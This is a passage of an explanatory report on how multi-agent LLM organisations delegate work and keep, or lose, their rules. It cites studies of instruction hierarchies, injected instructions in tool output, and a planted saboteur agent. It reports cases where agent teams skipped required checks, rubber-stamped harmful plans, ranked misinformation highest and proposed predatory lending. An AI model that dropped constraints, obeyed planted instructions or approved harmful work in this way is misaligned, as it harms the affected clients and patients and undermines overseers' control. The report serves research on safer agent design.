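| Form of the answer | One page. For each liability or termination clause, give the supplier, the page, the exact wording and any condition attached. |
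| When to stop | When you have covered every such clause in all three contracts, or after one hour. |
| When to escalate | If a clause has two readings that would change the ranking, send me both. Do not try to settle it yourself. |

With this brief, the missing notice period goes up to the manager as an open question.

The reason helps because no limit can list every case. An agent that knew only the ban might ask Cedar's local distributor, which isn't one of the three suppliers. An agent that also knew the reason could work out that this would reveal the comparison. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) makes a related argument about how Anthropic trains its Claude models, saying that good judgement plus a few well-understood rules tends to generalise better than unexplained constraints. It describes this as Anthropic's present understanding, and it concerns training,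 so it supports the advice about briefs only by analogy. Giving a reason can also lead an agent to ignore the ban. If Cedar's cover letter mentions a rival bid, the agent might decide that secrecy no longer matters, so it is safer to state the ban flatly and give the reason after it.

The extra words add little to what the agents have to read. Copying about 250 tokens to two specialists and six interns adds about 2,000 tokens, while the interns together read about 160,000 tokens of contracts.

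### Whether a prompt can leave nothing to choose

*AI Assisted Work*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, calls a prompt *sufficient* if the agent can complete the work "without arbitrary choice". To test a prompt, its writer imagines giving it to a stranger who is an expert in the subject but knows nothing else about the job. If the stranger would have to guess, the prompt is missing information.

The essay's example, a request to read five quarterly earnings reports and suggest a strategy, fails the test because the reports don't show how much financial risk the executives accept. The improved version adds that any sign of a future cash shortage is unacceptable, and that the company may draw on its credit lines under a certain condition. Even an expert couldn't have known these facts without being told. Phrases such as "Make no mistakes!" add nothing by this standard, because they don't settle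 any choice.

Information theory gives a compact way to write the idea. Let D be the decisions the requester cares about, P the prompt, M the material the agent can read and K its general knowledge. The prompt is sufficient if

H(D | P, M, K) = 0

where H is the uncertainty about D that remains once the agent has the other three. A manager can reduce H by writing more, but also by giving the agent access to material that contains the answer.

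A prompt can almost never be literally sufficient. The essay's example of a sufficient prompt asks for a login screen built from an existing brand kit, with a visual design matching the most popular app on the App Store. The expert stranger would still have to ask which country's App Store, on what date, and what to do where the brand kit and the app conflict. Most such choices don't matter, so a more useful standard is that the prompt settles every choice that would change what the requester does with the result.

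A writer who lacks the relevant facts can't meet even this standard. In the supplier example, the manager didn't know about the plant closure, so it couldn't have warned the cost specialist to look for a minimum order. Rui Liu's manager for software repairs had a similar problem and did best with loose instructions until it had seen a first attempt. But a manager can ask for every condition attached to a price without knowing which ones matter. The 8,000-unit condition would then appear in the report, and the officer could recognise its importance.

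Unsettled choices add up as workers' mistakes do. If a brief leaves ten choices open and the agent guesses each one correctly 90% of the time, it gets all ten right only 35% of the time (0.9¹⁰). Settling five of them in advance raises this to 59%. The first choices to settle are those where a wrong guess is both likely and harmful.

The agent can also ask for clarification. Askell and colleagues want Claude to do this when a request is genuinely ambiguous, but they count needless questions on simple tasks as a fault. Asking is harder in a hierarchy than in a conversation with one person. An intern's question about order volumes has to pass through a specialist and a manager before it reaches the officer, and either agent may guess at an answer instead of passing the question on.

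### Expert personas

The poor brief opened by calling the specialist a world-class lawyer. Later experiments mostly support Ethan Mollick's warning that such a line doesn't make a model an expert. Luz de Araujo, Röttger and colleagues found in *Principled Personas* (2025) that expert personas usually improved performance or made no significant difference, but irrelevant details about the persona could lower scores by almost 30 percentage points. The remedies they tried worked only for the largest and most capable models. Giving agents invented biographies to make them feel more like colleagues therefore risks lower scores for no clear benefit.

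*When Does Persona Prompting Actually Help?* (2026) compared four ways of prompting on 1,140 questions, using 38 expert roles in six fields. The overall differences were small. With a persona, answers seemed more expert and better structured but were less direct and harder to read. Personas did best in advisory fields such as medicine and psychology. The questions were synthetic, and the AI models that judged the answers may have favoured length and professional vocabulary.

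In a hierarchy, agents often read each other's answers, and a manager may find it harder to question an answer that merely sounds more expert. Search Engine Journal reports on research in which personas improved tone and safety most in models trained more heavily to follow instructions, but also reduced factual accuracy most in those models. The article recommends neutral prompts for fact-checking and statistics. By that advice, an intern agent copying clauses from a contract shouldn't have a persona.

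These findings concern descriptions of expertise, but a role in a hierarchy also divides the work. Unlike "You are a brilliant cost analyst," the prompt "You handle costs, and another specialist handles legal terms" settles which clauses the agent should read.

### The standing of another agent's order

An intern may have the developer's standing rules, a specialist's order and a contract full of imperative sentences in its context at once. In 2024 OpenAI researchers proposed training models to rank such sources. In Willison's (2024) summary, the model checks whether a lower-level instruction supports or conflicts with the goals of the levels above it, so it can still follow harmless requests from less trusted sources. That version used GPT-3.5 Turbo and three levels of priority, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's new training dataset teaches AI models which instructions to trust*.

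OpenAI's *Improving instruction hierarchy in frontier LLMs* (2026) ranks instructions by source: system, developer, user, then tool. "Tool" means whatever a tool returns, such as a web page. Because developers outrank users, a developer can set up a maths tutor that doesn't give answers away, and a student who asks for the answer should get help with the first step instead.

Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic ranks instructions by whether a person or an agent wrote them. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), which describes how its models should behave, uses a chain of command to decide which instructions apply in a given situation, according to OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec*. *Many-Tier Instruction Hierarchy in LLM Agents* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) lists the Model Spec's levels of authority as root, system, developer, user and guideline. Anthropic's constitution uses *principals* for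 those whose instructions Claude should give weight to and on whose behalf it should act. Its examples are operators, who build products on Anthropic's platform, and users.

Under both schemes, the authority of an agent's order seems to depend on the type of message it arrives in, which the harness decides. If the harness delivers a specialist's order to an intern as a user message, the order has a user's authority. When the intern's list comes back to the specialist as tool output, it has the least authority, so any instruction in it counts as information about the contract, and the specialist needn't obey it. If the harness also puts the ban on contacting suppliers in the intern's system message, the specialist shouldn't be able to lift it.

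Text alone can't prove who sent it. A model receives everything in its context as one sequence of tokens, so "The officer says you may now contact Cedar" looks much the same whether the officer typed it, a manager inferred it or it appeared in a document. The harness can identify the source of each message because it delivered the message. But it can pass this on only through markers that the model has been trained to rely on, which leaves some risk that a model will treat text planted in outside material as an instruction. When a manager relays an approval, the worker can't verify it from the message alone. It is safer to keep approvals in a record outside the models, where the program that sends e-mail can check them.

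Claims of authority in the text sway models. *Position, Role or Label?* (Laddha, Pradhan and Srivastava, 2026) cites a study in which phrases such as "CEO requires" in a user message influenced models more than the system role did. It also cites an experiment on trivia questions in which a note from a "verified source" backing a wrong answer overturned 45% to 88% of correct answers in seven of eight models. Such phrases are routine in a group of agents modelled on a company, so a manager's confident error may be especially hard for a worker to resist.

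### How well models follow the ranking

Laddha and colleagues tested how much of a source's influence comes from its rank and how much from its place in the text. In one of their 1,080 scenarios, five sources each specify a different capitalisation style for the same field, and a program checks which style the model used. They ran 14 open-weight models, most with step-by-step reasoning both on and off, for a total of 26 configurations. The table gives ranges across configurations, counting only replies that followed one of the conflicting instructions.

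| Model family | Later of two messages wins | Operator's rule, sent first as a system message, wins |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 | 69% to 89% | 6% to 17% |
| Qwen 3.5 | 60% to 81% | 12% to 42% |
| gpt-oss | 51% to 58% | 63% to 76% |

When an operator's rule at the start conflicted with something later, models in both Qwen families usually followed what came later. This is a serious weakness for a hierarchy, because standing rules normally come before a manager's order. But when two lines within a single message conflicted, the models followed the first 72% to 95% of the time in every configuration. OpenAI trained its gpt-oss models to rank sources, which probably explains some of their advantage, though they also differ from Qwen in other ways.

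On tasks that involved calling a tool or writing a file, the operator's rule did worse in the system message than as labelled text in a user message, by 6 to 49 percentage points across all 26 configurations. The reason is unclear, because the system message also contained the tool descriptions. The instructions were mostly single invented lines and the largest model had 122 billion parameters, so the results may not extend to the strongest commercial models.

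When models chose one of two conflicting instructions, they also rarely mentioned the conflict. At most 2.9% of these replies flagged the problem or hedged, so a manager reading one usually has no sign that the worker dropped an instruction.

In *IH-Benchmark*, McCauley, Kan and Martin (2026) tested 32 configurations, including commercial models, and found much better results. On average, models followed the system message 84.6% of the time when a user's request conflicted with it. When an instruction in a tool's output conflicted with the user's request, they followed the user 69.6% of the time. Overall scores ranged from 33% to 98%. Claude Opus 4.6 resisted every conflicting instruction that came through a tool.

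The kind of rule mattered too. Models obeyed a ban on one particular tool 89.5% of the time, but a ban on all tools only 53.2% of the time. They obeyed rules about what a tool could act on, the closest match to the supplier ban, in 91.5% of cases. If six interns each faced such a conflict and each independently had a 91.5% chance of obeying the rule, all six would obey it only 59% of the time. GPT-5.4 obeyed every rule about tools that conflicted with a user's request, so the choice of model makes a large difference.

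Stronger wording in the system message, such as an instruction to ignore attempts to override the rule, also raised average compliance, from 78.3% to 93.2% on a shared set of scenarios. When the message also prescribed the exact refusal, the score fell to 85.0%. But a reply then had to contain that refusal to pass, so the lower score doesn't show that models broke the original rule more often.

Models differ in how they rank system and user messages, even on simple matters of format and style. *How Language Models Choose Sides* (2026) tested eight models on conflicts between the two. Some favoured the system message, some favoured the user, and for others the channel made no difference. Llama-3.1-8B usually followed the user, but its internal activity predicted which message it would follow. Altering that activity raised its compliance with the system message from 13% to 53%. The work covered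 only four conflicts, and customers who use a model over the internet can't alter its internal activity.

Training can improve a model's obedience. In *IH-Challenge* (2026), Guo, Ceron Uribe and colleagues trained GPT-5-Mini on simple conflicts that a short program can grade, such as a rule to answer only "yes" or "no" followed by a message meant to get around it. The average score across 16 benchmarks rose from 84.1% to 94.1%. According to OpenAI, the score on conflicts between developers and users rose from 0.83 to 0.95, while the score on those between system and developer messages stayed at 0.86. After the training, the model's win rate against the older o1 in ordinary chat fell slightly, from 0.71 to 0.66.

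#### More than two ranks

A company of agents may need more ranks than system, developer, user and tool, because one order to an intern might contain instructions from an officer, a manager and a specialist. Zhang and colleagues tested whether models can follow ranks written into the text. Each instruction had a number, and the models were told that lower numbers take priority. The 853 tasks used up to 12 ranks. Gemini 3.1 Pro did best, at 42.7%, and GPT-5.4 scored 39.4%, although OpenAI had reported over 99% for the earlier GPT-5 on tests with two ranks.

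The strict scoring makes these results look worse than they are. A model passed a task only if it satisfied every winning instruction, and each coding task had about six. GPT-5.4 passed 60.9% of the coding tasks when it reasoned at length. A model that handled each instruction correctly 92% of the time would get about the same score, because 0.92⁶ is 0.61.

A separate comparison gives better evidence that ranks themselves cause trouble. Zhang and colleagues kept the number of instructions to satisfy the same and raised the number of ranks from 6 to 12, which also raised conflicts from none to as many as 11. Accuracy fell by 7 to 24 percentage points, depending on the model. With GPT-5.4, shifting the rank numbers by up to three while keeping their order also changed the outcome of 16% of tasks, though some of this may be ordinary variation between runs.

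The supplier example needs only three or four ranks, and newer models may handle them better. But Laddha and colleagues found that none of their configurations respected even two declared ranks in at least 95% of usable replies. Written ranks are good enough for choosing between two report formats, but they are a poor safeguard for a rule that an agent must never break.

### Order and limits fixed in code

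A harness can enforce the order of steps, as Rui Liu's program did for software repairs. *From Skills to Talent* (Yu, Fu and colleagues, 2026) describes OneManCompany, a system that arranges agents like a company whose chief executive is the only human. A manager agent still decides how to divide a project, and can change the division while work is under way. But the harness stores the parts as a tree and records their dependencies. It controls their progress with a *finite state machine*, a program that allows each task only certain states, such as "processing" and "completed", and only certain moves between them. Yu and colleagues say the design guarantees that a project ends, that tasks never block one another forever, and that work can resume after a crash.

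In the supplier example, such a program would hold back the recommendation until all six interns' lists had arrived, while a manager working from a prompt alone might start writing after four. Limiting the e-mail tool to the lawyers' addresses enforces the ban on e-mailing suppliers, even if nobody copied the ban into an order.

Code prevents skipped steps, endless rounds and forbidden actions, but only those that somebody anticipated. An address filter can't detect whether a message to the lawyers asks them to telephone Cedar. A rule that is too strict can also block useful work, such as emailing an outside law firm that the company has hired but whose address isn't on the list. Code can guarantee that a project will end, but the recommendation may still be wrong.

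### Roles and results that a program can check

Yu and colleagues criticise earlier systems for defining roles through descriptive prompts, which can describe abilities the agent doesn't have. They instead define a role with a package called a *Talent*, which contains its prompts, tools, scripts and reference files, and a record of how it performed on tests. A Talent runs inside a *Container*, which connects it to the rest of the company through six fixed interfaces for running a task, queueing tasks, announcing events, storing memory, assembling the prompt, and checking before and after the work. A human-resources agent shortlists Talents from an online market, and the human chief executive chooses one.

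The interface that assembles the prompt is a natural place to attach the officer's own sentence to every order. Every agent would then receive the sentence, though some might not obey it.

Contracts can also cover results. Each intern might have to return the supplier, the page number, the exact words of the clause, and any condition attached to it, or "none found". A program can then check that the page exists and contains those words, which catches invented quotations and missing page numbers. It can also reject a blank conditions field, so an intern can't skip that question unnoticed. But a false "none found" would pass, so a reader who understands the supplier's contract still has to look for conditions the intern missed.

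The main drawback is that someone has to design the form in advance, and anything without a field may be left out. A clause letting Cedar sell the company's order data fits none of the fields above, so the form needs a space for unexpected findings. Test records for roles also have limited value if the manager uses them badly, as the models in Gao and colleagues' experiment often did.

OneManCompany completed 84.67% of the work on PRDBench, a test of building whole software projects, 15.48 percentage points above the previous best. The comparison can't show how much the contracts contributed, because it covers the entire system, including its planning, reviews and hiring.

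### Managers trained to delegate

The manager has to judge what each worker needs to know, because this can't be written into code or contracts. *AOrchestra* makes the judgement explicit by having the manager choose four things for every worker: its model, task, tools and context. For Cedar's prices, a manager might choose a small model, the task of listing price clauses, read-only access, and a context containing the contract and the officer's request. The manager chooses all four again for each new worker, which avoids both fixed roles that don't fit the task and general-purpose helpers that lack relevant background.

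With Gemini-3-Flash, the system did 16.28% better than the strongest alternative across three benchmarks. The gain is relative, like a rise from 50% to about 58%. It measures the design as a whole, not the effect of training. The evidence for training is that the small Qwen manager improved after learning from examples of orchestration. The system can also use records of past runs to find cheaper combinations of models.

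Training could reduce failures caused by a manager's habits, such as leaving out background or choosing an unsuitable worker. Training requires many example tasks with reliable scores, and what the manager learns about one set of workers may not apply to the next. It also can't supply facts the manager never received, such as the plant closure.

A less obvious drawback is that training rewards only what the score measures. If the score for a supplier comparison depends only on choosing the cheapest contract, omitting the ban on contacting suppliers doesn't lower a manager's score. It might even raise it, because a worker that writes to Cedar gets a quick answer about the notice period. The trainers would have to include tasks where breaking the ban is possible and would help, and count any breach as a failure.

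## Experiments on whether agent organisations keep to their rules

A manager may mean no harm when it leaves the ban on contacting suppliers out of its orders, but the agents under it still don't receive the ban. If this happens often, a group of agents will break rules that the same model keeps when it works alone. Shen, Zhu and colleagues (2026) tested this on 12 jobs in *AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents*. They gave each job to a single agent and to an organisation of agents running on the same model, mainly Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1. They scored how well the result served the business and how closely it followed Anthropic's published rules for its models.

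### Twelve jobs with a temptation built in

Ten of the jobs went to a simulated consultancy. Its managers (such as a research director) oversee other agents, its specialists each cover one area (such as costs), and its interns do single tasks (such as searching the web). At every turn the agents email others on their contact lists, and a specialist called the communications director writes the proposal for the client. The single agent received a list of the same roles and an instruction to imagine their discussion before writing, so that merely mentioning the roles would not give the organisation an advantage.

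Each client's request resembles a case in which a US federal agency took action against a company. In one request, a bank wants 25% more profit from consumer lending and mentions that its most profitable borrowers often come from poor or minority communities. This resembles the case of Countrywide Financial, which paid $335 million to settle claims of discriminatory lending.

The other two jobs went to a software team, where a project manager divides the work among coders and another coder must approve each piece. One job was to write a program that recommends 50 news articles from a collection in which false stories tend to attract more views. The other was to write a program that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, when treating a patient costs eight times as much as discharging one.

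Shen and colleagues scored the programs by running them on new data and counting views or costs, and false articles or missed cases. For the consultancy, language models graded each proposal from 1 to 7 on its business value and on eight principles adapted from Anthropic's constitution. The researchers then rescaled all scores to between 0 and 1. Here, "ethics score" means how well a proposal followed those principles or how safe a program was. Shen and colleagues do not claim to measure ethics more broadly.

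### How far the organisations strayed

A single agent given the bank's request refused to target vulnerable borrowers and proposed a programme to improve customers' financial health. An organisation given the same request proposed finding districts with household incomes below $45,000 and selling loans there with 18-month refinancing cycles. The single agent scored 0.1 for business and 1.0 for ethics on this request, and the organisation scored 0.8 and 0.35, according to Shen, Zhu and colleagues' blog post about the study. Across all ten requests, organisations scored 0.55 higher on business and 0.48 lower on ethics than single agents. The ethics gap on the two software jobs was about 0.15.

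Single agents refused more often, and refusals get nearly perfect ethics scores, but this explains only about 22% of the gap in the consultancy. On the original scale of 1 to 7, the single agents' lead was 2.92 points with refusals included and 2.27 without them. Single agents also led when both groups were given the same request. On one about expanding a social media app, they scored 6.53 and the agent organisations scored 3.41.

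The graders were language models, which may reward cautious wording. Shen and colleagues therefore asked people to rate 74 proposals without knowing which system had written them. The raters had to judge what would happen if a company carried out the proposal, whatever caveats it contained. On a scale from 0 to 1, they gave the organisations' proposals an average of 0.38 and the single agents' 0.72. The model graders gave the same proposals 0.42 and 0.85, a somewhat larger gap. Only one person rated each proposal, and the raters were paid members of the public with no special training in ethics.

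A more serious objection is that every task puts profit and principle in conflict. No program can meet both targets in either software job, and the consultancy's clients all ask for something close to what a regulator has punished. The results show which one an organisation favours when it has to choose, but they are poor evidence about ordinary work such as comparing three supply contracts.

The business score is biased against agents that decline the harmful part of a request, because its rubric marks a proposal down for addressing a more ethical problem than the one the client posed. The claim that organisations are more effective is therefore less well supported than the claim that they follow the rules less closely.

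### How a constraint gets lost

In one run of the news job, an agent wrote in the project's documentation that the system should minimise misinformation. A different agent wrote the ranking code, which gave each article a score of

0.7 × misinformation + 0.3 × confidence

and put the highest scores first. False articles made up 88% of this team's recommendations, compared with 20% for a single agent, and neither of the two agents had seen the other's work. It may have been a blunder, since putting the most suspicious articles at the top would make sense in a program meant to flag them. The damage is the same either way, but more testing could cure a blunder, while a preference for views over truth would need a different remedy.

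Transcripts from the consultancy show a similar division. Agents with broad roles raised ethical concerns, while those responsible for financial projections or web searches just did their tasks. Single agents saw the whole request and always discussed its ethics.

Li and Wang (2026), in *Governance at the Boundary*, counted such losses directly, using a bank's checks on its customers as the task. They counted a fact as lost if an agent found it but the written handoffs didn't pass it on to the agent that had to act on it. With Qwen2.5-32B, a mid-sized open model, a three-stage pipeline lost 9 of 16 facts that had to cross two handoffs, and a manager with subagents lost 22 of 26. A single agent has no handoffs, so it can't lose facts this way. The managed group found more facts than the single agent, 26 against 16, but only four reached the agent that had to act on them.

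The losses led to both missed checks and false alarms. Sometimes nobody screened a company's hidden owner. In other cases, the agent in charge raised an alarm about a bank customer who shared a name with a politician, because it never learned that their birth dates and nationalities differed.

With GPT-4.1 mini, the losses were 1 in 30 for the pipeline and 1 in 18 for the managed group, so a model that writes better summaries may largely avoid the problem. The agents handled 8 of 596 cases entirely correctly, so the results are better evidence about missing facts than about whether a competent system would keep to its rules.

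Stronger models still drop qualifications. In *Do Senior Agents Do Their Job?*, Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had eight models, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, act as chair of a parliamentary inquiry and report what witnesses had submitted. Some claims came with two stated limitations, such as a small sample. The chairs dropped both limitations from between 20% and 65% of the claims they cited, depending on the model. This is the same kind of loss as the missing condition on Cedar's price cap. Models acting as judges did much better with a false statement that they could check against the court record, repeating it as fact in only 2.9% of rulings.

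Repeated summarising can also corrupt a shared record. Strange Loop Canon's *Aligned Agents Still Build Misaligned Organisations* describes a simulated service company whose client suffers an outage. Five agents from different departments each described the cause in terms that suited their role, and built on what the others had written. The billing system ended up with the compensation clock stopped, although the outage had lasted long enough to entitle the client to a credit review. All five agents received decisive evidence in round five but did not change the record. A single agent given the same events kept it accurate. The author tried several scenarios before finding one that worked, so the simulation shows that this can happen but not how often it does.

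### Objections that nobody acts on

Some of the consultancy's agents objected, but other agents ignored their emails and then stopped writing to them, so the objections rarely reached the agent that wrote the proposal. Agents that stayed in the discussion tended to add caveats to a harmful plan instead of rejecting it. The bank's proposal, for example, included a scheme for documenting business reasons that would withstand regulators' scrutiny.

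Reviewers in the software team were no more reliable. In one run, an agent devised a strategy that maximised misinformation and asked another agent to approve it. The second agent had written a more balanced method itself, but approved the strategy without mentioning that the two conflicted. More often, reviewers ran the existing tests and approved the work.

A second layer of seniority may add little protection. In a test modelled on academic peer review, Xie and colleagues had one agent recommend whether to accept a paper and another make the final decision. In cases where most of the reviews were vague and argued against the paper's real outcome, the second agent agreed with the first 933 times out of 944. It still agreed 891 times out of 939 when its prompt told it to overrule recommendations that merely counted votes. The second agent corrected almost nothing, though this doesn't prove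 that it deferred to the first, because both could read the same files.

Psychologists call it *diffusion of responsibility* when people do less about a problem because others could also act. In *Aligning AI Teams*, Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) measured something similar in agents. Several of the researchers also worked on the earlier study, so this one is a follow-up and not an independent replication. A project manager and eight coders had to build a sepsis program that caught at least 95% of cases at an average cost of no more than $1,000 per patient. Treatment cost $4,000 and discharge $500, and 28 of the 100 test patients had sepsis. The budget therefore covered treatment for 14 patients, half of those who needed it.

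Claude Sonnet 4.6 then read the transcripts and noted whether any agent had run the finished program on real records, seen it miss patients and tried to fix it. With Anthropic's Mythos Preview, teams did all three less often than single agents, even though any of a team's nine agents could have done them. Across five models, single agents caught 24 percentage points more of the sepsis cases than teams did. The difference shrank to 4 points once Srinivasan and colleagues allowed for these three behaviours.

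This is good evidence that neglecting checks matters on the sepsis job, but it can't prove that the neglect causes the gap, because nobody assigned the behaviours at random. The model that labelled the transcripts also already knew each run's result, which may have influenced its labels even though it had to quote evidence for them. On the news job, the same three behaviours accounted for only 16% of a 12-point gap.

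### Whether better models close the gap

Shen and colleagues repeated their experiment with Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic had evaluated specifically for safety as an agent. The table shows how far organisations scored above or below single agents.

| Jobs | Opus 4.1, business | Opus 4.1, ethics | Opus 4.5, business | Opus 4.5, ethics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consultancy | +0.550 | −0.483 | +0.062 | −0.045 |
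| Sepsis treatment | +0.163 | −0.154 | +0.013 | −0.007 |
| News recommendation | +0.087 | −0.142 | +0.098 | −0.142 |

The gap in ethics scores between single agents and organisations almost disappeared in the consultancy and the sepsis job. On news recommendation, Opus 4.5 raised both scores by about 0.21, so the organisations remained just as far behind.

OpenAI's models showed no consistent gap between single agents and organisations. GPT-4.1's ethics scores were low even when it worked alone, which left little room for an organisation to do worse, and GPT-5-mini often failed to send its emails in the right format. When Shen and colleagues graded GPT models against OpenAI's Model Spec, single agents did better on only some requests, including the bank's, where they led by 1.4 points. These results leave open whether the effect occurs outside Claude. The abstract of an earlier version, *AI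 Organizations Are More Effective but Less Aligned than Individual Agents*, reported the pattern "across all settings", but the evidence fits the "can be" in the later title better.

Opus 4.5 might suggest that the problem fades as models improve, but later Claude models don't bear this out. On the sepsis job, Srinivasan and colleagues found that teams caught fewer cases than single agents by these margins:

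| Model | Gap on the sepsis job |
|---|---|
| Sonnet 4.6 | 1 percentage point |
| Opus 4.1 | 5 points |
| Opus 4.6 | 35 points |
| Opus 4.7 | 36 points |
| Mythos Preview | 59 points |

On the news job, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, at 3 points, while the other four models' gaps were 12 to 17. Nobody could have predicted a team's behaviour on one job from the same model's results on the other. Newer models have since overtaken all of these models. Developers seldom test how agents behave in groups. In *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents*, Anderson reports knowing of only one such evaluation in the safety reports that accompany new models, apart from some basic capability tests of Claude Opus 5.

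### Rank and division of labour

Shen and colleagues tested whether the consultancy's hierarchy of bosses and interns affected its scores on business and ethics. They sampled 90 versions of the consultancy with 3 to 16 agents, organised as hierarchies, around a central hub, in flat structures or with random connections. Structure made little difference, though hierarchies and hubs scored slightly lower on both measures. The share of agents whose prompts told them to disregard ethics mattered much more.

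Srinivasan and colleagues also compared a flat team of eleven agents with a team of twelve in which a partner delegated through four managers. With Opus 4.7 and prompts that put business first, the flat team scored 0.81 points lower on ethics than the single agent, and the hierarchy scored 0.95 lower. When only the four requests with complete data were counted, the flat team scored 0.68 lower and the hierarchy 0.51 lower, so neither arrangement has a clear advantage over the other.

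Dividing the work is therefore a more likely cause than ranking the agents, but all these organisations divided it, so the comparisons can't isolate its effect. Group discussion may have a separate effect. Keshmirian, Baltaji and colleagues (2025), in *Many LLMs Are More Utilitarian Than One*, had two or three copies of a model discuss moral dilemmas without dividing the work. In dilemmas about harming one person directly to save several, the odds of a more accepting judgement were about 1.8 times as high in groups as alone. All six models, none of them Claude, shifted in this direction, although GPT-4.1 did so only in groups of three. The result shows that agents' moral judgements can change even when no information is lost in a handoff, though accepting such a sacrifice isn't the same as breaking a developer's rule.

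Rank can still matter between two agents. In *Do LLM Agents Mirror Socio-Cognitive Effects in Power-Asymmetric Conversations?* (2026), agents given the lower-status role were more likely to comply with unsafe requests than agents given the higher-status role. In *Why Do AI Agents Break Rules?* (2026), purchasing agents had standing instructions that included a legal requirement to use certified suppliers for larger orders. Signals from managers, such as authorising an exception, led to many violations. Pressure from employees could make compliant agents break the rule, but it could also make agents that were breaking the rule comply. So a senior agent's influence may help or harm, depending on what it asks for. An experiment that averages over whole organisations could easily miss both effects.

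### Remedies and their costs

Srinivasan and colleagues tried several ways to bring teams back to the standard of a single agent. In one, the project manager writes a *safety document* stating what the whole system must achieve, and shares it with every coder before dividing the work. In another, the manager makes one of the eight coders a *safety lead*, who is responsible for the safety of the finished system and may change any file. The table gives each method's improvement in safety score over an ordinary team, in percentage points, with results from all five models combined.

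| Change | Sepsis job | News job |
|---|---|---|
| Group chat | +12.5 | +4.3 |
| Safety document | +15.2 | +5.3 |
| Safety lead | +26.4 | +1.5 |
| Document and lead together | +31.8 | +8.5 |
| Replacing the team with a single agent | +24.1 | +12.4 |

The combination was the most reliable. On the sepsis job it made teams safer than single agents, though a program that catches more cases also treats more patients and goes further over budget. The document probably makes agents more cautious in general, since it did not lead them to test the program more often. On the news job the lead alone achieved almost nothing, and with Opus 4.6 the team scored 8 points below a single agent even with the combination.

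Reviews by dedicated reviewers, fellow coders or the manager did not reliably help, even when the prompt asked reviewers to consider the safety of the whole system. On the sepsis job, neither making every coder personally responsible for safety nor requiring coders to report concerns to the manager closed the gap. The lead differs from these measures because it gives one agent both the duty to look at the whole system and the power to change it. In the consultancy, an ethics lead outside the normal chain of delegation, but with explicit authority over the team, raised Opus 4.1's organisations above the single agent's score.

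Shared information may help too. In some of Strange Loop Canon's failed attempts to produce a false company record, all the agents could read the same lasting memo, and they behaved more like a group editing one note. This is only an anecdote, but it is consistent with the safety document.

Reminding senior agents of their duties partly works. In Xie and colleagues' peer-review test, when most reviews were vague and contradicted the paper's real outcome, agents sided with them 48% of the time, compared with 28% when their prompts spelled out what the role required. But when most reviews were detailed and supported the real outcome, the same reminder reduced how often agents agreed with them from 99% to 91%, so some of the improvement came from agents becoming more likely to disagree with any majority.

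Constant suspicion can do more harm than good. In *Bad Apples in the Kitchen*, Heo, Kim and Suh (2026) had four agents play a cooking game and secretly instructed one of them to disrupt the work while sounding cooperative. For every type of disruption, the others named the culprit in at least 88% of episodes. But when the culprit kept moving ingredients to inconvenient places, they both named it and described what was going wrong only 31% of the time, and they showed no clear recovery. Prompts that told the players to identify whoever was causing trouble helped in this hardest case, but when there was no saboteur, the same prompts cut the number of soups the team finished by 37.5%.

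## What transcripts show about failed delegation

Srinivasan and colleagues learned from transcripts that some teams never ran their finished program on real records. A transcript records what the agents wrote, which tools they called and, if it is complete, what information each agent had at the time. In the three-supplier example, it would show that the 8,000-unit condition was in the intern's list of Cedar's clauses and missing from the cost specialist's report, so a reader could see where it was lost. But it couldn't show whether a single agent reading all three contracts would have kept the condition, because nobody ran that agent. Transcripts of failed runs alone also can't show what causes failure, since successful runs may contain the same lapses.

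### Fourteen ways for a team to fail

The best-known catalogue of such lapses comes from Cemri, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* They collected runs of seven multi-agent systems on programming, mathematics and general assistant tasks. Human experts first read about 150 transcripts without a fixed list of failures in mind, and worked out categories from what they saw. Three annotators then labelled small batches independently, discussed their disagreements and sharpened the definitions. By the end their agreement averaged 0.88 on Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance:

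κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

The full collection has 1,642 runs, too many to read by hand, so OpenAI's o1 model did most of the labelling. It matched the experts on 94% of labels, but its kappa was only 0.77, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than chance. Those two figures imply that chance alone would produce about 74% agreement, which is high because most failure modes are absent from most runs.

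| Group | Failure mode | Share of all failures |
|---|---|---|
| System design (44.2%) | Repeating a finished step | 15.7% |
| | Not recognising when to stop | 12.4% |
| | Disobeying the task's requirements | 11.8% |
| | Losing earlier parts of the conversation | 2.8% |
| | Disobeying the assigned role | 1.5% |
| Misalignment between agents (32.3%) | Acting against one's own stated reasoning | 13.2% |
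| | Drifting away from the task | 7.4% |
| | Not asking for clarification | 6.8% |
| | Restarting the conversation | 2.2% |
| | Ignoring another agent's input | 1.9% |
| | Withholding information | 0.85% |
| Checking of results (23.5%) | Checking wrongly | 9.1% |
| | Checking partly or not at all | 8.2% |
| | Stopping too early | 6.2% |

One run can contain several of these failures. In one example, a supervisor asked a phone agent to log in to an account. The phone agent knew that the username had to be a phone number but didn't say so, and the supervisor didn't ask. After several failed logins, the supervisor gave up.

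Failures like that one are a small part of the total. Only three modes clearly involve one agent failing another (not asking, ignoring input and withholding information), and together they make up about 10% of failures. An agent working alone can also repeat a step, stop too early or act against its own reasoning. Much of the catalogue therefore describes weak agents rather than weak organisation, even in the group named after misalignment between agents.

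### Repairing two of the systems

Cemri and colleagues also used their findings to repair two systems, which is a better test of causes than reading transcripts. In one of them, ChatDev, agents play the executives, programmers and reviewers of a software company that writes small programs. Junior agents sometimes ended a discussion before it had covered every requirement, so one repair rewrote the prompts to let only the more senior agent end it. Another changed the structure so that the work repeated until the chief technology officer agent confirmed that the programmers had addressed every review.

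The second system solves school mathematics problems. Its improved prompt added a section on verification. Its new structure divided the work among a solver, a coder and a verifier, and allowed only the verifier to end the conversation.

| Version | ChatDev, small programs | ChatDev, short coding problems | Mathematics, GPT-4 | Mathematics, GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 25.0% | 89.6% | 84.8% | 84.3% |
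| Improved prompts | 34.4% | 90.3% | 89.8% | 89.0% |
| New structure | 40.6% | 91.5% | 85.5% | 88.8% |

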